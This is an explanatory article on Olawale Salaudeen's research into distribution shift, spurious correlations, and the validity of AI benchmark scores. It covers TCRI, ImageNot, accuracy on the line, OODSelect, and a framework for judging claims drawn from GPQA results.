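# Olawale Salaudeen on measurement validity in AI evaluation and defining AGI

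## Who is Olawale Salaudeen, and how did they come to study AI evaluation?

Olawale Salaudeen is a machine learning researcher who studies why AI models fail when conditions change and what can be concluded from a model's test scores. Their early work was mostly about making models more robust. Much of their later work is about evaluation, which means testing AI systems to judge or compare them. It includes a framework for matching claims about AI to evidence and a co-authored proposal, "A Definition of AGI" (2025), for scoring AI systems against human cognitive abilities.

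### Career

Salaudeen earned an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering at Texas A&M University, then switched to computer science for a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Their adviser was Sanmi Koyejo, whose lab at Stanford they joined as a visiting student in autumn 2022. They also interned at Sandia National Laboratories, at Google Brain with Alex D'Amour, at the self-driving car company Cruise and, from autumn 2023, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems with Moritz Hardt. Their work with Hardt led to ImageNot, a study of whether rankings of image models stay the same when the dataset changes.

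After defending their dissertation in summer 2024, Salaudeen joined Marzyeh Ghassemi's Healthy ML Lab at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. They added a post at the Broad Institute in spring 2025 and that summer began a fellowship at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. Schmidt Sciences describes the MIT and Broad posts as previous ones, but in April 2026 Salaudeen still listed all three positions on their own website. They also wrote there that they were looking for tenure-track positions starting in autumn 2026, and they named no new employer.

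### The vocabulary of the problem

A hospital might train a model on past chest X-rays to predict whether a patient has pneumonia, then test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks could be 5,000 scans that radiologists have already read, and the model might agree with them on 92%, which is its score. A second hospital might then adopt the model, but have younger patients and run its wards differently. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

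Some shifts are harmless. A shift is dangerous when it exposes a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in some data but fails when conditions change. For example, staff at the first hospital might X-ray pneumonia patients in bed with a portable machine that produces slightly different images. A model can then score well by recognising the machine. If the second hospital uses portable machines for everybody, that shortcut stops working. In domain generalization, developers try to prevent this by training the model on data from several settings, or domains (here, hospitals), so that it works in settings it has not seen. Domain adaptation is easier because developers can first look at data from the new hospital, usually without diagnoses attached.

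Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a test score. Agreement with radiologists on those 5,000 scans is a criterion, something one can measure directly. Skill at diagnosing pneumonia is a construct, an abstract property one can measure only through indicators, so a claim about it needs more evidence than the 92% score alone. Whether the result also holds in other settings, such as the second hospital, is a separate question of external validity.

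In the dissertation *Towards externally valid machine learning*, Salaudeen (2024) treats spurious correlations as a main obstacle to external validity and causal reasoning as the way around them. The dissertation also sets out construct validity conditions for benchmarks of distribution shift, which a benchmark must meet to measure robustness. Two papers at the 2024 AISTATS conference cover the methods side of this research.

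### Separating lasting features from shortcuts

*Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) starts with a model of how the data arise. An image $X$ combines two kinds of hidden features. Domain-general features $Z_{dg}$, such as cloudy patches in the lungs, have the same relation to the label $Y$ in every domain $e$ (here, every hospital). The relation between the label and spurious features $Z_{spu}$, such as the look of the portable machine, varies across hospitals. The domain can affect the features but has no direct effect on the label. The paper represents the cases it considers with three causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect.

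- **Causal**, $Z_{dg} \to Y \to Z_{spu}$. Vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, and the spread affects how many people wear masks.
- **Anticausal**, $Z_{dg} \leftarrow Y \to Z_{spu}$. Pneumonia causes cloudy patches, and it also causes staff to fetch the portable machine.
- **Fully informative**, $Y \leftarrow Z_{dg} \to Z_{spu}$. Severe illness leads to both readmission and a long stay, so length of stay predicts readmission without causing it.

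Ordinary training, which minimises average error over all the training data, is enough in the fully informative case. Length of stay adds no information about readmission beyond what severity provides, so a model gains nothing by relying on it. The proof, which the paper takes from earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues, shows that a classifier can put a small weight on the spurious feature and still be optimal in every domain, but not that training will keep the weight small. In the causal and anticausal cases, the spurious feature does add information. A model that already uses the appearance of the lungs can predict better by also using which machine took the picture, and ordinary training rewards it for doing so.

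Earlier methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) look for features whose relation to the label stays constant across the training domains. The trouble is that IRM may need about as many training domains as there are spurious dimensions, which for images is hopeless. Salaudeen and Koyejo use another property, one that holds in both of the hard graphs:

$$Z_{dg} \perp Z_{spu} \mid Y, e$$

Once you know the hospital and whether the patient has pneumonia, you can't learn anything more about the machine from the cloudy patches. They call this target conditioned representation independence (TCRI), and first proposed it in *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization*, a 2021 workshop paper.

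Nobody hands the model the two ingredients separately, so the network has to learn two feature extractors, $\Phi_{dg}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$. For each training domain it minimises

$$R^e(\theta_c \circ \Phi_{dg}) + R^e(\theta_e \circ [\Phi_{dg}, \Phi_{spu}]) + \beta\, L_{TCRI}(\Phi_{dg}, \Phi_{spu})$$

The first term is the error of a single predictor, shared by all hospitals, that uses only $\Phi_{dg}$. The second is the error of a separate predictor for each hospital that uses both sets of features, which pushes the two sets together to keep all the useful information in the image. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes statistical dependence between the two sets, measured separately among sick and healthy patients. After training, only $\Phi_{dg}$ and the shared predictor are used.

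If $\Phi_{dg}$ captures only one of two causes of a disease, leaving the other to $\Phi_{spu}$, the independence condition fails. Among patients with the disease, those without the first cause are more likely to have the second, so $\Phi_{dg}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$ become dependent and the penalty rises. A similar argument applies if $\Phi_{dg}$ captures some of the spurious features and leaves the rest to $\Phi_{spu}$. The paper therefore concludes that, under its assumptions, the condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying $Z_{dg}$.

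However, independence is symmetric, so it also holds if the two extractors swap roles and $\Phi_{dg}$ ends up with all the shortcuts. The shared predictor has to prevent this, but training does little to make it do so when the shortcut correlates with the label in the same direction in every training hospital.

### What the experiments found

In a simulation with one lasting feature and one spurious feature, ordinary training gave them weights of 0.29 and 0.71, respectively. IRM's weights were about the same. TCRI's were 1.01 and 0.06, close to the ideal of 1.04 and 0.

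The paper then reports results on three image datasets. In ColoredMNIST, a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colours agree with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time depending on the domain. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. In Spurious PACS, artistic style is correlated with the label in one domain, the correlation is reversed in another, and a third domain contains ordinary photos. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photos from cameras at four locations. Each domain served in turn as the unseen test domain. The table gives the average accuracy across the test domains, then the accuracy on the worst one, both in per cent; "best rival" is the highest figure from any of seven other specialised methods.

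| Dataset | Ordinary training (average / worst) | Best rival (average / worst) | TCRI (average / worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.6 / 10.0 | 52.0 / 10.2 | 59.6 / 45.1 |
| Spurious PACS | 57.2 / 31.2 | 58.8 / 37.7 | 63.4 / 62.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 44.2 / 35.1 | 48.6 / 39.9 | 49.2 / 40.4 |

The worst-case gains on the first two datasets are large, but TCRI was less accurate than ordinary training on some domains. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.6% on the ColoredMNIST domain where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and from 97.6% to 65.0% on the photos in Spurious PACS. TCRI scored between 62% and 65% on all three Spurious PACS domains, but it is hard to know how much of that consistency is robustness without the accuracy of a model that always guesses the more common of the two classes.

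Part of TCRI's advantage also comes from how the researchers chose the final model. Researchers usually tune a method's settings by keeping the version that does best on held-out data from the training domains. On ColoredMNIST, that favours models that use colour. TCRI could instead select by its own independence condition. When Salaudeen and Koyejo let every method tune on data from the test domain, IRM's worst-case accuracy on ColoredMNIST rose from about 10% to about 62%, against 65.7% for TCRI. So IRM could produce a fairly robust model, but the usual selection rule didn't pick it. On Terra Incognita, the same change put ordinary training ahead of TCRI on average, 52.9% to 51.2%. TCRI still looks like the better method where shortcuts are strong, but by much less than the table suggests.

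### Adapting when nobody recorded the cause

TCRI discards whatever varies between hospitals. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024), which Salaudeen co-authored, adjusts for it instead. Suppose the two hospitals serve populations that differ in some unrecorded way, $U$, which affects both how scans look and how common pneumonia is. The right prediction for a given scan then differs between the hospitals. But there may be a proxy $W$, a noisy indicator of $U$ such as the patient's medical history. There may also be concepts $C$, such as the clinical signs a radiologist notes, through which the image relates to the diagnosis.

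The method never tries to reconstruct $U$. At the first hospital, it learns which proxy values tend to go with which images and concepts, and then uses the diagnoses to fit a "bridge function" $h(w,c)$ that links proxies and concepts to the label. Because the shift changes only how common each value of $U$ is, the same function works at the second hospital. There the method needs only unlabelled records, from which it learns the proxies and concepts that go with a given scan $x$, and it averages the bridge function over them:

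$$\mathbb{E}_q[Y \mid x] = \int h(w,c)\, dQ(w,c \mid x)$$

Here $q$ and $Q$ refer to the second hospital. If no concepts are available, labelled data from several hospitals can replace them, provided that $U$ has a limited number of categories and there are at least as many hospitals as categories.

On three simulated tasks with several source domains, the method outperformed every other method tested. On the first task, its AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.885, compared with 0.806 for the next best method and 0.943 for a model trained on the target domain. Its lead was smaller on the third task, where it scored 0.857 and the next best method scored 0.848.

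Adaptation had mixed results on real chest X-rays. Tsai and colleagues resampled a hospital dataset so that a patient's sex predicted the label nine times in ten in the source data, then weakened and reversed that link. With age as the proxy and the text of radiology reports as the concepts, adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. This test favored adaptation because the labels also came from the radiology reports. With two source domains and no reports, adaptation failed, barely beating a model trained on the pooled source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too alike.

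### What both methods take for granted

TCRI's guarantee requires that one of the three graphs is correct, that the hidden features and the label are linearly related, that no information is lost when the features combine into an image, and that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Real X-rays could easily violate these assumptions. For example, sicker patients probably have both denser patches and more bedside scans, which would leave the two related even among patients with pneumonia. In the anticausal graph, the theory also doesn't cover a hospital that simply sees more pneumonia.

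The proxy method can handle that last difference if $U$ accounts for it. But it assumes that everything else stays the same once $U$ is fixed, that the first hospital's data include every kind of patient seen at the second, and that the observed data vary enough with $U$ to reveal its effects. This last assumption, called completeness, is hard to check. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) addresses the case where completeness fails by grouping together the values of $U$ that cannot be distinguished using the proxy.

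### The question about benchmarks

Assumptions like these are so hard to verify that much depends on testing. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported in 2020 that on standard domain generalization benchmarks, ordinary training did about as well as the methods designed to beat it. Salaudeen and Koyejo therefore chose datasets where they knew ordinary training would fail. They also included a small experiment, in an appendix, on how the choice of domains affects the outcome.

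They kept the hardest ColoredMNIST test, in which colour indicates the correct label only 10% of the time, and changed only the training data, by adding another domain. When colour was right 70% of the time in the added domain, ordinary training scored 16.3% on the test. When it was right only 20% of the time, ordinary training scored 52.6%, and GroupDRO, a rival method to TCRI, rose from 36.4% to 71.4%, overtaking TCRI's 65.4%. When the training data contains opposite shortcuts, even a method not designed to avoid shortcuts is less likely to rely on colour. The researchers could see this on ColoredMNIST because they had assigned the colours themselves, but they note that with photographs or medical scans it is generally hard to know which of the two situations a benchmark represents.

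By April 2024, Salaudeen's *Publications* page listed a paper in preparation, "Towards Accurate Benchmarking of Domain Generalization". Later that year, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) examined which existing datasets could serve as useful tests. Salaudeen's research had begun with how to make a model robust, and it now also covered whether benchmarks could tell a robust model from a fragile one.

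## When do benchmark results carry over to new data?

A benchmark result can be said to carry over if a model's accuracy stays the same on new data, or if accuracy falls but the best model remains the best. Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt found strong evidence that rankings are stable in image classification. In later papers with other co-authors, Salaudeen argued that a stable ranking can hide the failures that robustness research is meant to prevent.

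### ImageNot and the ranking of architectures

Much of computer vision in the 2010s developed around ImageNet, a photo collection whose best-known version has 1,000 classes of about 1,000 images each, with labels checked by people. Researchers designed many neural network architectures specifically for it, so another dataset might have favoured different ones. Salaudeen and Hardt tested this in *ImageNot* (2024; journal version 2026) by building a dataset of the same size that differs from ImageNet in almost every other way.

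They started from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They took candidate classes from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and removed any that ImageNet uses, any with too few images and any that a filter flagged as unsafe. They then used RoBERTa, a language model, to compare image captions with each noun's dictionary definition, and kept the 1,000 classes with the closest matches. Nobody checked the labels by eye. RoBERTa handles only text and was not trained on ImageNet, so this step shouldn't have favoured ImageNet-like pictures.

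The resulting classes include "cleats" and "batter", whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. The labels are also much noisier than ImageNet's. A classifier trained to guess which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

Most earlier studies tested ImageNet-trained models on new images. In 2019, for example, Recht and colleagues recreated the ImageNet test set and found that accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% while the rankings hardly changed. But all of those models had learned from the same photos, which could explain the stable rankings. So Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot and tested them on held-out ImageNot images.

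A researcher who knows the expected ranking can also reproduce it accidentally by tuning each model until it ranks where expected. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set rules in advance. Each architecture started from the settings its developers had used on ImageNet, and each got the same number of tuning runs. They would widen the range of settings only if a model failed to train, and they would then widen it for every model.

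The ranking came out identical, with EfficientNet V2 first and AlexNet last. Accuracy ranged from about 0.57 to 0.85 on ImageNet and from about 0.4 to 0.6 on ImageNot. The absolute scores are far apart, but the best model beats AlexNet by nearly the same factor in both cases:

$$\frac{0.85}{0.57} \approx 1.49 \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5$$

Across all nine architectures, accuracy relative to AlexNet on one dataset had a correlation of 0.99 with the same quantity on the other.

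Salaudeen and Hardt note limits to this finding. When they trained the architectures on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped, so the ranking of closely matched models is uncertain. ImageNet was also the better dataset for pretraining. Most importantly, their claim is about using benchmarks to compare architectures, and they warn against assuming that it also applies to using benchmarks to measure what a model can do.

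The study is also limited because all nine architectures had already succeeded on ImageNet. A design that did badly there and was forgotten might have done well on ImageNot, and this experiment could not have found it. So the study supports the claim that ImageNet's winners were real improvements more strongly than the claim that research centred on ImageNot would have produced the same architectures.

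In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka also find rankings easier to defend than scores. They ask what one must assume to treat ImageNet results as evidence about image classification in general. The assumptions look weak for absolute error rates, since accuracy falls sharply after small changes to the images. But they think the evidence for rankings is good enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. They cite ImageNot and a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, which they describe as showing that rankings are preserved almost perfectly across tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt describe the Kornblith study more cautiously, saying that the correlations were strong but the rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets.

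### Methods and models

ImageNot tests methods rather than models. A method is a training recipe, such as an architecture and the procedure for fitting it, and a model is the result of running that recipe on particular data. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, a 2025 paper by Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, is named after this distinction.

A method's absolute score depends heavily on the dataset. Noisy labels and hard classes lower every method's score, so the ranking of methods need not change. This is roughly what happened on ImageNot. A trained model's score on new data also depends on which patterns it learned from its training data and whether those patterns still hold.

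Language model leaderboards mostly compare finished models trained on different data. Suppose one model beats another by five points on a mathematics benchmark. Its developer may have a better training method, or may have trained it on more mathematics, in which case the order could reverse on legal questions. Separating the two explanations as ImageNot does would require using both training methods on the same data, which is very expensive for large models. A customer may not care which explanation is right, but needs to know whether the finished model will work on their own tasks, which can't be determined from ImageNot's stable rankings.

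### Accuracy on the line

Trained models often keep their ranking on new data too. Accuracy on the line is the finding that, across many models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together along a line. If so, the way to do well on shifted data is to do well on familiar data. That would help explain why ordinary training matched the specialised methods on DomainBed, the seven-dataset testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

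Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make spurious correlations harmful. Many researchers had concluded instead that such correlations rarely do much harm in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about the paper, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the new test photos also show cows on grass, the shortcut keeps working, and a model that ignores the background gets no credit for doing so.

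A benchmark meant to test reliance on shortcuts is well specified, in this sense, if avoiding them pays off on the new data. Write $f_{stable}$ for a model that uses only stable features and $f_{all}$ for one that uses everything that helped in training. The requirement is then

$$\text{accuracy}_{new}(f_{stable}) > \text{accuracy}_{new}(f_{all})$$

In an earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that for a shift to satisfy this condition, the spurious correlation must either reverse on the new data or become sufficiently weak.

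An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a stable feature gives the right answer 75% of the time everywhere. A spurious feature is right 90% of the time in training, but 80% under one shift and 20% under another. If the two features err independently, a model trained in the ordinary way should follow the spurious feature whenever they disagree, so its accuracy equals the spurious feature's.

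| Invented example | Training conditions | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stable feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows each feature half the time | 82.5% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| Follows the spurious feature | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Under the first shift, the spurious feature is less reliable than before but still predicts better than the stable one. A researcher running this benchmark would find that ordinary training performs best and might conclude that shortcuts are harmless. The stable feature predicts better only under the second shift. Any shift that pushes the spurious feature below 75% would have the same effect, even if the correlation doesn't reverse.

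The same numbers explain the connection with accuracy on the line. If a model follows the spurious feature in a share $\alpha$ of cases and the stable one otherwise, its accuracy in per cent is

- $75 + 15\alpha$ in training conditions,
- $75 + 5\alpha$ under the first shift,
- $75 - 55\alpha$ under the second.

As $\alpha$ grows, accuracy in training conditions rises. Accuracy on the new data also rises under the first shift, a pattern called accuracy on the line, but falls under the second. Salaudeen and Chiou's team therefore treats a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies as a warning sign, because a well-specified benchmark should not produce one. They found this correlation in most leading domain generalization benchmarks. They also identified benchmarks that do not show it and urged researchers to prioritise those.

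The slope of the line also depends on which models one compares, which weakens this diagnosis. In the invented example, suppose every model follows the spurious feature half the time and the models differ only in how well they read the stable one. Then the models that read it better do better everywhere, even under the second shift, and the line slopes upwards although the shortcut makes all of them much less accurate. The diagnosis works only if some models rely on shortcuts more than others.

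Ordinary research practice can remove that variety. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point out that studies often keep only the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data. Such studies would exclude any models that trade a little of that accuracy for robustness. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between performance on familiar and new data in real datasets, even among models that share one architecture.

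The benchmark's purpose also matters. If a hospital expects conditions like those of the first shift, the model that uses the shortcut is the better choice, and a benchmark with accuracy on the line would correctly rank it higher. "Misspecified" means that the benchmark is a poor test of methods for removing spurious correlations, but it may still predict average accuracy reasonably well in places much like the test set.

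### What the average can hide

Even a benchmark with accuracy on the line may contain harmful shifts that affect only some of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples in six widely used datasets, treating two hospitals in one dataset separately.

For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the training settings. They recorded which models classified which new examples correctly. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for a group of examples on which the models that do best on familiar data tend to do worst. It minimises

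$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{ID},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}) + \lambda\,(S - \|s\|_1)^2$$

Here $\text{acc}_{ID}$ lists every model's accuracy on familiar data, and $\text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}$ lists their accuracies on the selected new examples. The researchers rescale both with a standard transformation before computing the correlation. The vector $s$ gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and the last term keeps the total weight close to the chosen group size $S$. Because the weights vary smoothly, the researchers can search for the group by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks.

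On the full test sets, all of the benchmarks showed accuracy on the line. The table gives each benchmark's largest group with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for an inverse relationship.

| Dataset and task | New examples | Largest inverse group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, finding or no finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
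| Camelyon, tumour or normal, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, tumour or normal, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in different artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 within the group of 55,000. In Terra Incognita, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 within a group of 1,000 photos. The selected photos include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out tend to resemble the training data, with bobcats in daylight in the middle of the frame, for example. In the X-ray group, one category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) was more common than in the full set, at 68% against 61%, but the share of scans with no finding was almost the same.

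Because OODSelect looks for negative correlations, the search itself could create them. With enough examples to choose from, it could find a group that happens to produce a negative correlation for a given set of models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the groups using one set of models and measured the correlations on others. Random groups of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Groups of the most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one, so the search wasn't merely collecting hard or mislabelled cases.

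These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they are less conclusive about the cause. The models used for the final measurement learned from the same training data as those used for selection, so the two sets of models will share many tendencies, not all of which are spurious correlations. Wrong labels could also contribute, because in a two-way task a better model is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabeled example. The most-misclassified groups suggest that wrong labels aren't the full explanation, but they mix such cases with images that are simply hard.

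The group sizes can also overstate how many patients are affected. MIT EECS's article about the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That is true of average accuracy over the group, but it need not hold for most patients in it. A scan that every model gets right adds the same amount to every model's score, so it makes the group larger while barely changing the correlation. For example, if better models did worse on 5,000 scans and every model got another 20,000 right, together these would form an inverse group of 25,000. The 77% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many patients are affected than to an estimate.

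There is better evidence that the inverse groups exist than for their exact extent or cause. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they write that it "can be" one. "Can be" fits the evidence better, especially given how small the group in PACS is.

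### Why stable rankings and hidden failures can coexist

Salaudeen has published evidence both that rankings survive a drastic change of dataset and that the best models can be the worst on a large group of examples. These findings can both hold because the studies trained their models differently. In ImageNot, each architecture learned from the new dataset before being tested on it, while the models in the aggregation study were tested on new data using only what they had learned elsewhere.

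In the earlier example, staff at one hospital X-ray pneumonia patients with a portable machine. A better architecture is better at finding patterns that predict the label, including the look of the portable machine's scans, so the best architecture may also learn this shortcut most thoroughly. The second hospital uses portable machines for everybody. If it trains the same architecture on its own scans, there is no such shortcut to learn, and the architecture may well come first again. If it instead buys the model trained at the first hospital, that model could do worse than a weaker one on healthy patients, because it may misclassify them as having pneumonia based on the machine. It could still have the higher average score if there are enough other patients.

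ImageNot therefore gives a team choosing an architecture to train on its own data some reason to trust benchmark rankings, at least for image classification. A hospital buying a finished model needs results from its own patients, broken down by group, because a model with good average performance can still do poorly for some groups.

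## When does a benchmark score support a claim about an AI system?

A hospital buying a model can test it on its own patients, but many people who rely on AI have only a published benchmark score and a claim based on it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) set out a way to check whether the score supports the claim. They argue that the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for.

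### Measurement, evaluation and claim

Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The problems are the measurement instrument, and the 75% accuracy is the measurement. An evaluation is an interpretation of that number in context, for example as proficiency in competition-level algebra. A claim is a statement about the system, for example that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

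Salaudeen and colleagues think the 75% Olympiad score gives reasonable support to the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because they see a large overlap in technique. Claiming expert-level reasoning is a much bigger step, because that also takes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence of those. But a benchmark that fails as a test of reasoning can still support narrower claims, and the framework is partly a way of finding them.

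### Five forms of validity

The framework uses five forms of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing.

| Form | Question | Applied to the claim that Olympiad scores show reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do Olympiad problems cover enough of what counts as reasoning? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict later results? | Do systems that solve them also do well on tests of common-sense reasoning? |
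| Construct | Does the test measure the intended abstract property? | Do the problems require every component of reasoning and nothing else? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would the system do as well if the problems came in another format? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Would a focus on Olympiad problems lead researchers to neglect other reasoning skills? |

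Construct validity has three parts. Structural validity means that the scores reflect the construct's expected components, such as the different subskills of reasoning. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as experts' assessments. Discriminant validity means that the scores don't simply track something else, such as memorisation or verbal fluency.

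Which of these matters most depends on three questions:

1. Is the claim about a criterion or a construct?
2. Did the test measure that same thing?
3. If not, does the score support the claim directly, or only through an intermediate construct?

Any claim based on a benchmark score needs a check of content and external validity. When the claim is about a criterion other than the one measured, criterion validity matters most. If nobody has data on that criterion, the argument has to rely on a construct, which needs its own support. A claim about a construct always needs construct validity.

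### GPQA, one claim at a time

The main worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are designed to be hard to answer with a web search, and experts with PhDs get only 65% right. Anthropic has presented GPQA scores as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

The narrowest claim is that a system with a high score can answer similar multiple-choice questions. The test measures this ability directly, so criterion and construct validity are trivial. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge. The questions could still leave out important topics, and Salaudeen's team recommends mapping their coverage systematically. The team also writes that without a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests, nobody has verified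 that the results generalise.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 Stanford brief for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, says GPQA has been shown to generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but doesn't name any. The paper's wording is more cautious than the brief's and fits the evidence better.

A broader claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general, including open-ended ones and those from fields such as medicine or engineering. Human experts' accuracy gives some standard for comparison. Evidence is missing on whether GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams, and whether they predict a system's later performance across scientific fields. Researchers could collect this evidence by giving many systems the same set of tests.

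Medical diagnosis is further away. The most direct approach would be to check whether systems with higher GPQA scores also diagnose patients more accurately. If they did, a hospital could use the score as a predictor even if nobody agreed on what GPQA measures. Without such data, the argument needs a chain:

$$\text{GPQA accuracy} \to \text{scientific reasoning} \to \text{medical reasoning} \to \text{accurate diagnosis}$$

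Each inference needs evidence, and a GPQA score alone provides little even for the first. A system could answer chemistry questions well and still be bad at identifying which of a patient's symptoms matter.

The broadest claim, that a high score shows general reasoning ability, requires all five forms of validity. It is unclear whether multiple-choice questions from three sciences capture the structure of reasoning, and the original GPQA study did not compare scores with other tests of reasoning. Memorised facts might also explain a high score. GPQA's designers compared experts with people who could use Google, which helps to rule out simple look-up, but the time limits on those people complicate comparisons with AI. An employer who takes the score as proof of general reasoning might replace staff with a system that is only good at structured multiple-choice questions.

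In the brief, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA mostly supports the narrowest claim, that the claim about science in general needs more evidence, and that the claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported. A system may well have general reasoning ability, but anyone who says so needs evidence other than its GPQA score.

### Do near-perfect scores change the argument?

The best systems now answer almost every GPQA question correctly. The highest score on LLM Reference's *GPQA* page is 96.4%, which the research group Epoch AI recorded for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. That is about 191 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the subset evaluators mostly use. Vals AI no longer tests new models for its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its index of model intelligence in September 2026. Both gave saturation as the reason.

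Scores this high leave little doubt that the best systems can answer these questions, although the questions are public and some may have appeared in training data. High scores don't make the broader claims any easier to support. Even a perfect score on multiple-choice science questions would provide no evidence of how well a system answers open-ended questions or works with patients.

In fact, saturation makes some of the missing evidence harder to collect. To find out whether GPQA predicts anything else, researchers need systems with clearly different scores. Psychometricians call the lack of such differences restricted range. The top ten systems on the Vals AI list score between 93.18% and 95.45%, a gap of fewer than five questions. If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample, a system with 95% accuracy has a standard error of

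$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{198}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, so much of the order among those ten could be chance. Adding older systems restores the range, since the list goes down to 27%. But newer systems tend to be better at almost everything, so GPQA scores would then correlate with almost any other test.

Salaudeen's team counted the gap between AI systems and experts as support for the benchmark's credibility, but the best system now scores 96.4% on the Diamond questions, so experts could be ahead by at most 3.6 points. That score isn't comparable with the experts' 65%, which covers all 448 questions, because the Diamond subset contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly.

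### The missing map

The argument from GPQA to medical diagnosis needed a link between scientific and medical reasoning. A nomological network maps such links, showing how constructs relate to one another and to what one can observe. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. In a network for the Wechsler intelligence test, for example, arithmetic problems are an indicator of working memory, and matrix puzzles are an indicator of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An argument from arithmetic scores to puzzle scores therefore depends on the relationship between working memory and fluid reasoning, which researchers can check against people's test results.

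Salaudeen and colleagues think AI evaluation has no network describing how its concepts relate, because those concepts often emerge from practice rather than theory. Researchers build a "reasoning" benchmark and start using the word before anyone has worked out how reasoning should relate to knowledge or memory. A system might reason well about physics and badly about psychology, and an evaluator who had seen only the physics results could wrongly credit it with scientific reasoning in general. Salaudeen's team doesn't try to build a network for AI, which is a serious gap in the framework because its advice on constructs depends on having one.

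Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes a procedure for building a nomological network. Researchers would specify the network, design benchmarks for narrow tasks, and then check whether the scores correlate as expected from the network. This may be easier with AI than with people, since one model can take any number of tests. Freiesleben would start from networks for human abilities so that words like "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, while accepting that the abilities of language models may be organised differently.

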